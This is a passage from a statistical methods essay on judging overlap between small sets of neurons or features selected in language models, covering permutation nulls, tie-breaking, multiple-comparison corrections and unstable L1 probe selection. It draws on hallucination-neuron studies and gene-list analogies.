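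The method also requires enough other selections to fit the curve used to estimate the weights. It corrects only for the properties in the curve and treats the draws as independent apart from the weights. It can also overcorrect. If a neuron varies a lot because the model often hallucinates, its variance is part of the signal, and the method would treat a real overlap as a product of the selection procedure.

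### Nulls that rerun the selection

Researchers rarely know every property that a procedure favours, but they don't need to list these properties if they rerun the procedure in a setting where there should be no shared mechanism.

#### Unit sets for an unrelated task

The researcher keeps the model and the selection procedure but changes the task. For MedGemma's BioASQ answers, the new label could be whether the question asks for a number. The probe selects 7 neurons for this label, and the researcher counts how many of them are also among the 9 neurons selected in Gemma for hallucination on TriviaQA. Repeating this for several labels shows how much overlap an arbitrary task produces.

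The activations can be reused if the questions stay the same, so the main work is labelling. The control labels should divide the questions in similar proportions to the original labels and be about as easy to predict, since a very easy task may need only a few obvious neurons.

This control has an advantage over shuffled labels because it gives the probe a real pattern to learn. Some neurons may carry information useful for many classification tasks, and a probe may select them whenever there is something to predict. Shuffled labels wouldn't reveal this.

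The result depends on which tasks count as unrelated. A control task that needs some of the same processing as hallucination will make the null too strict, and one that involves very different text will make it too easy to beat. For example, in Pan and colleagues' tests, related subjects shared more neurons in layer 25 than dissimilar ones did, so some of their overlap is specific to the subject matter. In layer 5, overlap was high but differed little between related and dissimilar subjects.

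#### An untrained model

Another option is to run the procedure on a model with the same architecture and random weights. Any overlap there comes from the inputs, the architecture or the procedure, because the model has learned nothing.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, made this comparison for two models, the image classifier ViT and the language model Mistral 7B. They scored each neuron by comparing its average activity on one category of images or text with its activity on a reference dataset, then selected the highest-scoring neurons for each category. The selected sets averaged about 12.5% of the neurons in ViT and 3.4% in Mistral.

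Pairs of categories that shared many neurons in the untrained model also tended to share many in the trained one. After training, most of the extreme overlaps were smaller, but some similar categories, such as two groups of vehicles, overlapped more. In Mistral, the overlaps were lower overall after training.

Pochinkov and colleagues interpret the similarity as evidence for a form of the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a network's starting weights already contain useful subnetworks. But that hypothesis concerns the weights a particular model started from, whereas the untrained models apparently had fresh random weights. A simpler explanation is that similar inputs activate similar units even when the weights are random. PubMed abstracts and full articles, for example, share much of their vocabulary. Each model was randomly initialised only once, so the experiment doesn't show how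 much the pattern varies between initialisations.

An untrained model is easy to create, but with random weights it can't answer questions, so for the hallucination study the researcher would have to feed it the trained model's answers and keep their labels. Both datasets would also have to go through the same random model, or the neuron indices wouldn't correspond.

The main limitation of using an untrained model as the null is that training creates new selection biases. If a few neurons become highly active on all text during training, a procedure may select them every time, but the untrained model won't contain them. A low overlap in the untrained model therefore doesn't rule out a selection bias in the trained one.

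#### Shuffled labels

The label-permutation null keeps the trained model, the inputs and the activations, and removes only the connection between the activations and the labels. In this pseudocode, `select` is the full procedure from scores and labels to a unit set:

```
set_A = select(scores_A, labels_A, size = a)
set_B = select(scores_B, labels_B, size = b)
x = number of units in both set_A and set_B

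r = 0
repeat m times:
    shuffled_B = labels_B, shuffled between questions
    null_B = select(scores_B, shuffled_B, size = b)
    if number of units in both set_A and null_B >= x:
        r = r + 1

p = (r + 1) / (m + 1)
```

The labels should be shuffled between whole questions, because every question in the hallucination study has ten answers with the same label. Shuffling the labels answer by answer would break up these groups and make the null data more varied than the real data.

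The selected sets should also be the same size for real and shuffled labels. Shuffled labels usually have a weaker relationship with the neurons, so a probe with a fixed penalty selects fewer neurons, and smaller sets overlap less. This would make the real overlap look more impressive than it is. Adjusting the penalty until b neurons have non-zero weights, using the same rule for both kinds of labels, avoids this problem.

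Shuffling only labels_B tests whether the overlap depends on the labels in the second dataset. The researcher should then swap the roles of the two datasets and report both p-values. Shuffling both sets of labels at once is also useful, since it shows how much two selections overlap when neither has any signal.

Phipson and Smyth recommend this formula for p. If the labels carry no information, the real labelling is one of m + 1 equally likely labellings, so it belongs in the count. The simpler fraction r/m would give a p-value of zero whenever no shuffle reaches the real overlap. With 99 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01, and with 999 it is 0.001.

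The number of possible labellings also limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. For thyroiditis, Zhong and colleagues had 13 diseased samples and 3 normal ones in their main comparison. There are only 560 ways to assign those labels, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/560, or about 0.0018. With hundreds of labelled questions, this isn't a concern.

Each shuffle requires a new fit but no new text from the model, so a few thousand shuffles are manageable. Reaching a p-value of 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ would require more than two trillion.

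The shuffles can still help with very small p-values, because we can use them to estimate the effective pool. If the average overlap across the shuffles is μ, the effective pool is about ab/μ. For sets of 9 and 7, an average of 0.063 shared neurons would mean an effective pool of 1,000. If 100 shuffles produced no shared neurons, the pool would be larger than about 2,100 with 95% confidence, and the hypergeometric p-value for sharing 3 would be at most about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

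This last step is an extrapolation that assumes shared neurons appear independently, but a probe may select several related neurons together. The researcher should therefore report the permutation p-value first and the extrapolated value separately.

### Patterns that come with the labels

Shuffling labels can't separate the property a researcher wants to study from another property that always accompanies it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found this problem in SAE features that seemed to represent reasoning. They ranked features by how much more active each was on written-out reasoning than on ordinary web text, and kept the top 100 in each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset.

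For each feature, they then inserted a few of the tokens that activated it most into ordinary text. This raised the activity of 45% to 90% of the features, depending on the combination. They tested 248 of the remaining features with examples written by another language model, and none met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict, since a feature must not respond to typical phrases and must respond equally to paraphrases. Ma and colleagues also don't rule out that reasoning is spread over many features.

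Two reasoning datasets could therefore produce overlapping feature sets because both contain words such as "wait". Shuffling the labels would break their connection with those words as well as with reasoning, so the real overlap would still be larger than the overlap under shuffled labels. The test would correctly show that the labels matter, but not whether the overlap comes from reasoning or from the words.

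A partial solution is to shuffle labels only among examples with the same surface pattern. In the hallucination study, questions that the model always refuses all have the label "hallucinated". If the researcher shuffles refusals and other answers separately, the refusals keep their labels, so overlap from neurons associated with refusing can also appear under the null. The same approach works for answer length or question type if enough of the groups contain both labels. If every reasoning text contains "wait" and no other text does, shuffling within groups changes no labels, and the researcher needs different data.

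The alternative is to include the suspected pattern in the selection procedure, as Zhong and colleagues did when they compared Alzheimer's disease with thyroiditis. They first found 117 genes that were more active in both diseases, against 83.2 expected by chance (p = 8.9 × 10⁻⁵). They then repeated the analysis with measures of immune activity as additional variables, because both diseased tissues show signs of it. The overlap was 27 genes, against 26.0 expected, when they adjusted only the Alzheimer's data, and 13, against 12.6 expected, when they adjusted the data for both diseases.

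The adjusted lists were much shorter, which makes an excess harder to detect, but the excess also nearly disappeared. At the original ratio, the adjusted Alzheimer's list would have shared about 37 genes with the thyroid list instead of 27. Immune activity therefore seems to account for most of the overlap. Whether that makes the overlap spurious depends on the question, because immune activity may be part of what the two diseases have in common. Similarly, if adjusting for refusals removed the neurons that Gemma and MedGemma share, the overlap would no longer be evidence for a general hallucination mechanism, but it could still reflect a shared response to questions the models can't answer.

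## Reading an overlap of a few units

The overlaps in the hallucination study contain four, three, one and zero neurons. With counts this low, one neuron more or less can change the conclusion. The hypergeometric p-value is of little use for detecting this sensitivity because it is tiny for any count above zero.

### One shared unit

Two small random sets of a and b units, drawn from a pool of N, share at least one unit with probability of about ab/N. In a pool of 348,160 neurons, this probability is below 0.05 when ab is below about 17,850, so a single shared neuron is significant at the 0.05 level even for two sets of 133 neurons. The hallucination sets are far smaller. For the nine possible pairs of a Gemma set and a MedGemma set, ab ranges from 8 to 63, so one shared neuron would have a p-value between 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ and 1.8 × 10⁻⁴.

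These values depend only on the sizes of the sets and the pool, so a researcher knows before comparing any addresses that a pair's overlap will be significant exactly when it contains at least one match. Calling the overlap significant therefore adds almost nothing to reporting that x is at least 1.

A single match can come from one neuron with highly variable scores. Suppose the scores of one neuron out of 348,160 vary so much that the probe selects it in a third of all runs, whatever the labels. Two unrelated runs then share it with probability 1/9, roughly a thousand times the probability under random selection. Three matches are less likely to arise this way, but with ten such neurons, two unrelated runs would share at least three of them about 9% of the time.

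Biologists often don't count a single match as an overlap. Lai and Ge (2014), in *Meta-Analysis of Gene Expression Signatures Reveals Hidden Links among Diverse Biological Processes*, compared 1,065 lists of genes from experiments on the plant Arabidopsis, and treated two lists as overlapping only if they shared at least two genes. DAVID, an online tool that looks for known categories of genes in a list, uses a modified Fisher's exact test called the EASE score, which removes one shared gene before calculating the p-value. *Integrative Bioinformatics Across Proliferative and Non-Proliferative Cell States Reveals Novel Cytokinesis Genes* explains that DAVID sets the score to 1 if there is only one shared gene. According to *Pathway-GPS and SIGORA*, this adjustment is meant to stop a few genes from a small pathway from looking as significant as dozens from a large one.

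### Removing one shared unit

Any study of a small overlap can use this check. In the table below, x drops by one while the set sizes stay the same, as if one of the two searches had returned a different neuron.

| Comparison | a, b | x | J | p | J with one fewer | p with one fewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: TriviaQA and BioASQ | 10, 8 | 4 | 0.286 | 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.200 | 9.6 × 10⁻¹³ |
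| Gemma TriviaQA and MedGemma BioASQ | 9, 7 | 3 | 0.231 | 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.143 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Gemma: TriviaQA and NQ-Open | 10, 4 | 1 | 0.077 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0 | 1 |

The Jaccard index falls by 30% in the first row and 38% in the second, so neither value precisely measures how much the sets share. *Glucocorticoid Receptor-Dependent Gene Regulatory Networks* notes that the EASE adjustment has a negligible effect on categories supported by many genes. Its effect is also negligible for the 45 features that the two instruction datasets share.

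The p-values in the first two rows rise by factors of 40,000 and 30,000 but are still tiny. This was bound to happen under random selection, where any remaining match is significant. The check is more informative when the effective pool is smaller. Removing one neuron raises the pool size at which the overlap between Gemma and MedGemma stops being significant from 64 to about 160.

If the models share only three neurons and one of them keeps appearing in the sets for unrelated tasks, the researcher should report the overlap without that neuron.

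### Moving the cutoff

Changing the cutoff is a broader check because it can add matches as well as remove them. For an L1 probe, the researcher sets the cutoff through C, the inverse of the penalty's strength, so a larger C usually selects more units. *Neuron 4288*, a page from the independent rerun that selected 38 neurons in Gemma 3 4B, shows that the neuron with the greatest weight at C = 1 was absent from the set at C = 0.3 and below, ranked fifth at C = 3 and ranked eleventh at C = 10.

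The number of neurons with positive weights rose from 38 at C = 1 to 219 at C = 3, which would make a single shared neuron more likely to occur by chance. The p-value for one shared neuron is 0.004 with two sets of 38 and 0.13 with two sets of 219.

The same C can produce different cutoffs in two studies. Cavus and colleagues also used C = 1, and their probe selected only 9 or 10 neurons for TriviaQA. C multiplies the classifier's error summed over all training examples, so the penalty is weaker relative to the error when there are more examples. Adjusting C until the sets reach a chosen size makes comparisons easier to interpret.

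For a top-k ranking, the researcher can plot x against k and add the overlap expected by chance, k²/N. A second line can mark the smallest overlap that would be significant at each k. In a pool of 348,160, these lines pass through the following values:

| k | Expected overlap | Smallest x with p below 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0003 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 1 |
| 200 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 3 |
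| 1,000 | 2.9 | 7 |

If two rankings share one neuron at k = 10 and still only one at k = 500, the p-value rises from 0.0003 to 0.51, which reporting only k = 10 would hide.

The two lists don't need the same cutoff. Cahill, Huo and colleagues (2018), in *Improved identification of concordant and discordant gene expression signatures*, describe a method that calculates the hypergeometric p-value for every pair of cutoffs in two ranked lists of genes and displays the results as a heat map. They warn that every point on the map may be significant, and their software can show the log odds ratio instead.

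They also revised the method to separate genes that change in the same direction in both studies from genes that change in opposite directions. Direction matters for the hallucination neurons too, because Cavus and colleagues kept neurons with negative weights as well as positive ones. A neuron could be in both sets even though high activity predicts a hallucination in one model and a correct answer in the other. Cavus and colleagues name the three neurons that Gemma and MedGemma share but don't give the signs of their weights. A common mechanism would require at least that the signs match, but a match would be weak evidence, since three random pairs of signs would all match one time in eight.

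#### The cost of searching for the best cutoff

The smallest p-value on such a map is the best of many attempts, so it needs correcting before it can be read as a p-value. Leibovich and Yakhini study this correction in *Mutual enrichment in ranked lists* (2014). Two rankings of N items have N² pairs of cutoffs, so the simplest correction multiplies the smallest p-value by N². This is safe but usually far too strict, because neighbouring cutoffs give almost the same lists. In one of their examples, with N = 100, the smallest p-value was 5.1 × 10⁻⁵. Multiplying by N² gives 0.51, while their tighter bound gives 0.026.

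For Gemma and MedGemma, N² is 1.2 × 10¹¹. If 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ had been the best result from all possible pairs of cutoffs, the simple correction would raise it to 0.051. The correction doesn't apply here because the probes set the cutoffs without reference to the overlap, but it shows how much an unrestricted search can weaken a result. A search limited to the top 100 neurons in each model would have only 10,000 pairs of cutoffs, and the corrected value would be 4.2 × 10⁻⁹.

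### Tied scores

A top-k cutoff is ambiguous when several units at the boundary have the same score. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) found a case where the rule for breaking ties created nearly all of the overlap. They trained transformers with 1,024 attention heads to predict the next step of short logical proofs, then extracted a circuit from each model. A circuit is a small group of connected components that preserves the model's answers with the rest disabled.

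Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which training held 75% of the weights at zero. They counted each head's connections in the circuit and took the ten heads with the most, but many heads had equal counts. When the code broke ties by the order in which it listed the heads, the Jaccard index averaged 0.666 on the examples that both models solved, which corresponds to about eight shared heads out of ten. Breaking the ties at random, with the same circuits and counts, lowered the index to 0.028, or about half a shared head.

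Breaking ties in a fixed order produces overlap because it selects heads from the same end of the list in both models. If the same 100 heads tie for ten places in each model, taking the lowest-numbered heads gives identical lists, while random choices share one head on average. Some of the effect remains even if the tied groups are unrelated. If each group is a random 100 of 1,024 heads, the ten lowest-numbered heads in each have about 0.8 in common on average, compared with 0.1 for ten chosen at random from each group.

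Sheng and Fu also scored the heads by a different method that left no ties at the cutoff. The index was 0.0059, close to their chance value of 0.0053. This result also gives no sign of shared heads, but it isolates the effect of ties less cleanly than the random tie-breaking does, because the two scores measure different things.

Ties are most likely when the score is a count, such as the number of prompts on which a feature is active. A researcher can include or exclude the whole tied group, or break the ties at random many times and report the average overlap. Sheng and Fu recommend stating the tie-breaking rule in the paper. Any permutation test should apply the same rule to the shuffled data.

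### Several comparisons, one of them reported

The six sets of hallucination neurons form 15 pairs, of which nine are across models, three are within Gemma and three are within MedGemma. Cavus and colleagues report the three within Gemma but only one across models. That one compares Gemma on TriviaQA with MedGemma on BioASQ, and they don't explain why they chose it over a pair with the same dataset, such as BioASQ in both models.

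The published neuron addresses provide some of the missing information. Of the three neurons shared by the reported pair, neuron 4146 in layer 16 is also in Gemma's set for BioASQ, and neuron 3593 in layer 26 is also in Gemma's set for NQ-Open. Each of Gemma's three sets therefore shares at least one neuron with MedGemma's set for BioASQ. The remaining six pairs may share none. If so, and if the two partly known pairs share only one neuron each, the average Jaccard index over all nine pairs is 0.045, about a fifth of the published 0.231. This possible difference matters more than any correction to the p-value for judging how much the models share.

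The comparisons are also not independent. Neuron 4146 is in three of the sets, so it contributes to three overlapping pairs, and a neuron in all six sets would contribute to 15. Every nonzero overlap that Cavus and colleagues report uses Gemma on TriviaQA, so any peculiarity of that condition, such as the share of questions that the model refuses, could affect them all. Lai and Ge faced a similar problem when two gene lists came from the same paper, and discarded those pairs as trivial.

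#### What the corrections do

Bonferroni's correction limits the probability of even one false positive, and it works however the comparisons depend on one another.

A false-discovery correction instead aims to limit the expected proportion of false positives among the results that pass. The usual version, by Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies the i-th by m/i. If a later product is smaller, the earlier result takes that value. Of the three comparisons within Gemma, the overlap between TriviaQA and NQ-Open has the second-smallest p-value, 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. Bonferroni's correction raises it to 3.4 × 10⁻⁴, and the false-discovery correction raises it to 1.7 × 10⁻⁴.

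Neither changes a conclusion here. Even across all nine pairs of Gemma and MedGemma sets, random selection would produce only 0.0008 matches on average, so a single match in any of them would still be very unlikely to arise by chance.

Lai and Ge had to correct for far more comparisons, because their lists, drawn from a pool of 28,024 genes, form 566,580 pairs. With a threshold of 0.05, as many as 28,000 pairs could pass by chance. They instead required a false-discovery value below 5 × 10⁻⁹, and 16,261 pairs passed. If the null were right, the expected number of false positives among these would be less than 0.0001.

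#### Why they can't repair a wrong null

Every correction assumes that the original p-values are valid. The probe selects the neuron described earlier in a third of all runs, regardless of the labels. With three Gemma sets and three MedGemma sets, that neuron has about a 50% chance of appearing in at least one set from each model. The Bonferroni-corrected p-value for such a match would be at most 0.0016. About half of all studies like this would therefore report a significant shared neuron after correction, even if the models shared nothing related to hallucination.

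The gene lists have the same problem. In the most densely connected part of Lai and Ge's network, one gene appears in 35 of the 46 lists. Lai and Ge interpret such genes as links between biological processes, which is reasonable when studying genes that respond to many treatments. But a gene that responds to almost any treatment is poor evidence that two particular treatments work in the same way, and a stricter threshold will not remove it from the overlap.

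Sheng and Fu tested the overlap between groups of connections, rather than heads, against two nulls. The Jaccard index was 0.163. The p-value was 0.040 under uniform random draws but 0.32 when the draws were weighted by the groups' scores. A correction for multiple comparisons would have raised the first p-value, but it would not have fixed the uniform null that made it too small.

Chikina and Sealfon (2014), in *Increasing Consistency of Disease Biomarker Prediction Across Datasets*, compared the top 5% of genes from studies of multiple sclerosis. The hypergeometric test doesn't give a true p-value for such lists, so they used its value only as a score and compared it with the scores they got after shuffling the patient labels. For most pairs of studies, the overlap was no greater than in the shuffled data.

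This approach can also account for the other choices in a small-overlap study. For each shuffle, the researcher repeats the search over cutoffs, the tie-breaking and all nine comparisons, then records the smallest hypergeometric p-value. The final p-value is the proportion of labellings, including the real one, whose smallest p-value is at least as low as the real labelling's. Because the shuffled data go through the same search as the real data, the final p-value accounts for the number of comparisons and the dependence between them.

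### No shared units

Gemma's sets for BioASQ and NQ-Open share no neurons. Cavus and colleagues' protocol treats a Jaccard index near zero as a warning that the signal is specific to a dataset or model, rather than part of a shared mechanism. But sets of 8 and 4 neurons are too small to support that conclusion.

Suppose each of the 4 NQ-Open neurons had a 30% chance of also being selected for BioASQ. The probability of no matches would be 0.7⁴, or 0.24. At a 50% chance it would be 0.06, and it falls below 0.05 only when the chance exceeds about 53%. Zero matches out of four are therefore compatible with anything from no sharing to half of the neurons recurring. This calculation treats the neurons as independent. If they tend to recur together, zero matches are even more likely.

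A rate as low as 30% is realistic. Only one of the 4 NQ-Open neurons is in the TriviaQA set, and even resampling the NQ-Open data changes about 40% of the selected neurons. For an empty overlap to have a probability below 0.05 at a 30% rate, the smaller set would need at least 9 neurons. At a 10% rate, it would need at least 29.

Other results from the same study also count against separate mechanisms. Cavus and colleagues trained a probe on NQ-Open and applied it to BioASQ without retraining. Its AUROC was 0.809 on BioASQ, higher than the 0.702 it scored on NQ-Open. The activity of neurons selected on NQ-Open therefore carries information about hallucination on BioASQ, although the BioASQ probe selected other neurons. The transferred probe ranked the answers fairly well, but its balanced accuracy was only 0.540 because its threshold for calling an answer a hallucination didn't carry over.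 A probe trained on BioASQ and applied to NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.646.

An empty overlap can occur even within a single task. Sheng and Fu cite work by Chen and colleagues (2026) arguing that one task in a language model can have several structurally different circuits that each preserve the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues found these circuits by penalising overlap during the search.

Sheng and Fu also caution that failing to reject a null is "not an equivalence test". To show that two sets are effectively separate, a researcher would choose the highest recurrence rate that counts as negligible, such as 10%, and then show that the data rule out anything higher. Four neurons are too few for this, because they can't rule out rates up to 53%.

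The table summarises what each size of overlap supports, using the three hallucination comparisons and the top 100 features for two instruction datasets.

| Shared units | Comparison | p | p with one fewer | What can be said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gemma: BioASQ and NQ-Open (8 and 4 of 348,160) | 1 | – | The sets are too small to distinguish no sharing from moderate sharing. The result doesn't show separate mechanisms. |
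| 1 | Gemma: TriviaQA and NQ-Open (10 and 4 of 348,160) | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 | Both searches selected one particular neuron. It may be worth testing, but it doesn't establish a shared set. |
| 3 | Gemma TriviaQA and MedGemma BioASQ (9 and 7 of 348,160) | 4.2 × 10⁻¹³ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁸ | Uniform random selection is not a plausible explanation. Evidence for a shared mechanism also requires a fairer null and the other eight pairs. |
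| 45 | UltraChat and Alpaca (100 and 100 of 65,536) | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰⁴ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁰¹ | The size of the overlap doesn't depend on any one feature. The features may still be ones that are active on most text. |

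## Unstable selection and correlated units

To judge the overlap between two sets of neurons, a researcher needs the rerun overlap, which is the overlap between two runs of the same procedure on the same model and task. Gemma's sets for TriviaQA and BioASQ share 4 neurons, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.286, but a second search on TriviaQA alone wouldn't return exactly the same neurons either. If two searches on one dataset typically reached an index of 0.3, then 0.286 between datasets would be about as high as could be expected. The index would show a real difference between the datasets' neurons if reruns reached 1.

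### Measuring the rerun overlap

Ideally, a rerun draws the same number of new questions from the same source and has the model answer them. Without new data, the researcher can split the dataset into disjoint halves and run the procedure on each. Another option is the bootstrap, which draws a new sample of the original size from the dataset, with replacement, for each run. Changing only the random seed tests only the random steps, such as generating the answers or training an SAE.

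These methods differ in how much data two runs share, and shared data makes the procedure look more stable than it is. Suppose two neurons predict the label equally well in the long run, and the procedure keeps whichever does better in its sample. Runs on separate data keep the same neuron half the time. But two bootstrap samples come from one dataset, so a neuron that happens to be ahead in that dataset tends to be ahead in both. If one neuron's lead over the other has correlation c between the two samples, the runs agree with probability ½ + arcsin(c)/π. For bootstrap samples c is ½, so they agree two thirds of the time.

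| Data for the two runs | Questions in one run that are also in the other | Runs that keep the same one of two equal neurons |
|---|---|---|
| New questions | none | 50% |
| Disjoint halves | none | 50% |
| Bootstrap samples | 63% | 67% |
| Training sets from one five-fold cross-validation | 75% | 77% |

Disjoint halves instead make the rerun overlap too low, because each run has only half the data and so detects real differences between neurons less reliably. Reporting the overlap from both disjoint halves and bootstrap samples gives a rough range.

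Like the label shuffle, the bootstrap should resample whole questions. If it resampled individual answers, with ten per question, a given question would be missing from only about one sample in 22,000, so any two samples would contain almost exactly the same questions.

In some published checks, the selections being compared share even more data. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which selects language-specific units, compares the units selected from each bootstrap sample with those selected from the full dataset, which contains every example in the sample. *RACE* (2026) makes a similar comparison for Qwen3-4B, using 378 programming problems. The top 1% of feedforward neurons from 300 problems had an average Jaccard index of 0.92 with the top 1% from all 378, but the 300 problems make up 79% of the full set. The index of 0.58 from 10 problems is better evidence about stability, because those 10 contribute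 little to the full ranking.

*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* reports high overlap between the units an L1 probe selected on repeated fits. For each of six text generators, the researchers fitted the probe 15 times, using five-fold cross-validation with three random seeds. The average Jaccard index between fits ranged from 0.67 to 0.76 across the generators. Any two training sets shared 75% to 80% of their texts, and the researchers had chosen the penalty and sample size partly because those settings gave stable selections.

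In their preliminary tests on GPT-4 texts, the Jaccard index rose from 0.433 with 1,000 texts per draw to 0.751 with 7,500. More data should make selection more stable, but part of the rise probably comes from shared data, because the pool apparently held only about 10,000 texts. Two draws of 7,500 would share about three quarters of their texts, while two draws of 1,000 would share only about a tenth. With 500 texts, the probe selected no neurons, and they reported this as an index of 1. Any report of rerun overlap should therefore include the number of neurons selected in each run.

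### Rerunning the search for hallucination neurons

Cavus and colleagues fitted their probe to five bootstrap samples of each Gemma dataset. They also ran two checks for correlated neurons.

| Dataset | Neurons selected | Bootstrap Jaccard | Neurons correlated above 0.7 with an unselected one | Neurons also at the top under an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.47 | 7 | 1 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.69 | 8 | 2 |
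| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.45 | 4 | 0 |

All three bootstrap values are below 0.7, which Cavus and colleagues suggest as an empirical guideline for the minimum value of a stable selection. For sets of equal size, these values mean that two runs share about 64%, 82% and 62% of their neurons.

The index of 0.286 between TriviaQA and BioASQ is lower than the rerun values of 0.47 and 0.69, but it is much closer to them than to 1. To make the comparison precise, let p_i be the probability that a run on the first dataset selects neuron i, and q_i the same for the second. Two independent runs, one on each dataset, share Σ p_i q_i neurons on average. Two runs on the first dataset share Σ p_i², and two on the second share Σ q_i². The ratio

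Σ p_i q_i / √(Σ p_i² · Σ q_i²)

is at most 1, and it equals 1 only if the two sets of probabilities are proportional. It compares the overlap between datasets with the most that the procedure's own instability would allow.

At the published set sizes, the bootstrap values correspond to about 6.4 shared neurons for two TriviaQA runs and 6.5 for two BioASQ runs. TriviaQA and BioASQ share 4 neurons, which gives a ratio of 0.62. TriviaQA and NQ-Open share one neuron, which gives a ratio of 0.25.

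Both ratios are probably too low, because the bootstrap overstates the overlap between reruns. If runs on separate data had a Jaccard index of only 0.33 for both TriviaQA and BioASQ, the ratio for that pair would be 0.89 rather than 0.62. The ratios are also imprecise, since one more or one fewer neuron shared between TriviaQA and BioASQ would change the 0.62 to 0.77 or 0.46.

The overlap between Gemma and MedGemma has no such benchmark, because Cavus and colleagues report bootstrap results only for Gemma. They ran the entire Gemma experiment on TriviaQA twice but don't report how many of the 9 neurons from the first run are among the 10 from the second. That number would measure rerun overlap more directly than the bootstrap does.

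In the BERT study, the overlap between reruns helps in interpreting the low overlap between text generators. The neuron sets for different generators had an average Jaccard index of 0.073, about a tenth of the rerun values. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the researchers compared generators using only neurons selected in at least 12 of the 15 fits. But if the generators share reliable neurons, this restriction should raise the overlap between them, so random variation in the selection is unlikely to explain most of the gap.

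### Why an L1 penalty picks one of several similar neurons

If two neurons carry almost the same information, a probe needs only one of them. Suppose neurons u and v are identical and the probe gives them weights w_u and w_v. The probe's error depends only on the sum w_u + w_v. If neither weight is negative, so does the L1 penalty, λ(w_u + w_v). For a given sum, the training loss is the same whether u gets all the weight, v gets it all or they share it, so the loss doesn't determine which neuron the probe selects.

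When two neurons are nearly identical, a small difference in the sample decides which one is selected. The algebra is simplest for the lasso, a linear regression with an L1 penalty, on scores rescaled to have the same spread. Suppose two such neurons, u and v, have a correlation of 0.98, and the penalty λ is 0.30.

1. In the first sample, u has a correlation of 0.41 with the label and v has 0.40. The regression gives u a weight of 0.41 − 0.30 = 0.11.
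2. Once u has explained its part, the remaining association between v and the label is 0.40 − 0.98 × 0.11 = 0.292. This is below the penalty of 0.30, so the weight of v stays at zero.
3. In a second sample, the correlations are reversed, 0.40 for u and 0.41 for v. The regression now selects v and leaves out u.

The two selections have no neuron in common, although both samples reflect the same relationship between the neurons and the label. In general, the weaker neuron drops out if its correlation with the label is more than (1 − ρ)(r − λ) below the stronger one's, where ρ is the correlation between the two neurons and r is the stronger one's correlation with the label. Here the threshold is 0.0022. With 1,000 examples, random variation changes the difference between the two correlations by about 0.006, so chance usually determines which neurons are selected. If both neurons have a true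 correlation of 0.40 with the label, the regression selects both in only about a quarter of samples.

Zou and Hastie described in 2005 how the lasso chooses arbitrarily from a group of correlated features. Cavus and colleagues cite this finding and regard the results of their own two checks as signs of the same problem.

In the first check, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. Only 17 of the 22 are distinct, because the datasets overlap and some neurons are counted twice. Chance alone wouldn't produce such correlations, since with 300 examples, a neuron's best match among 348,160 independent neurons would have a correlation of about 0.3.

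But a correlation of 0.7 doesn't make the choice between two neurons arbitrary. In the regression above, lowering ρ from 0.98 to 0.7 raises the threshold to about 0.03, and the probe selects both neurons in roughly 80% of samples. The selected neurons' highest correlations ranged from 0.613 to 0.973, so some of the choices were probably close to arbitrary and others were not. Cavus and colleagues also don't report how many neurons across the network have a partner above 0.7. If most do, the check describes the whole network rather than the neurons the probe prefers.

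The second check replaced the L1 penalty with an L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights and so favours spreading weight over similar neurons. If ten near-duplicates share a weight equally, each gets a tenth of it, and all ten may rank below a less informative neuron that has no duplicates. For each dataset, Cavus and colleagues took as many of the top neurons under L2 as the L1 probe had selected, and these included between 0 and 25% of the L1 choices. Groups of correlated neurons would produce such a disagreement, but differences in scale could also contribute, since an L2 probe on unscaled scores favours neurons with a large spread.

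Other studies also suggest that many neurons are interchangeable. The BERT study compared its L1 selection with a ranking that scores each neuron separately. For GPT-2 texts, the two methods selected 85 and 86 neurons, with at most 27 in common. *NeuroActiSep* (2026), which detects hallucinations from feedforward neurons, compared selected neurons with 250 random sets from the same layers. The selected neurons did better than the random average on Mistral for sets of up to 64, and slightly better on Llama for sets of up to 128. Beyond those sizes, it made little difference which neurons were used.

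#### The same problem in cancer research

Biologists debated unstable gene lists in the 2000s. Two well-known lists for predicting the course of breast cancer, with 70 and 76 genes, shared only three genes. In a pool of 20,000 genes, this overlap has a p-value of about 0.003, but researchers took its small size as a sign that the lists were unreliable.

In a 2005 paper, Ein-Dor and colleagues excluded the effects of different patient populations and laboratory methods by applying one method to one breast cancer dataset. They varied only which patients they used to select genes. The list still changed substantially, and many different lists predicted outcomes equally well. Many genes were related to survival with similar strength, and their ranking varied from one group of patients to another.

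Ein-Dor, Zuk and Domany (2006), in *Thousands of samples are needed to generate a robust gene list for predicting outcome in cancer*, estimated that a typical breast cancer study would need several thousand patients for two gene lists to share half their genes. Studies at the time had a few hundred at most, so a low overlap between the published lists was not evidence that the cancers differed.

### Two errors that don't cancel

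Arbitrary selection lowers the overlap between two models that share a mechanism. Suppose the models share a whole mechanism made up of groups of m interchangeable neurons, and each run selects one neuron from every group at random. Two runs then agree on a given group with probability 1/m, and the Jaccard index is about 1/(2m − 1), which is 0.33 for pairs of neurons and 0.11 for groups of five.

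Unstable selection lowers the overlap when two models do share units. If the selection procedure also prefers certain neurons, it raises the overlap even when the models share nothing of interest, which is why a fairer null is needed. These errors don't offset each other, and together they make it harder to tell whether the models share anything of interest.

The table compares two invented cases. In the first, two models share a mechanism of eight groups, each with five interchangeable neurons. The second is the earlier example, in which the models share no mechanism but ten highly variable neurons are each selected in a third of all runs.

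| | Average overlap | Probability of exactly 3 shared neurons |
|---|---|---|
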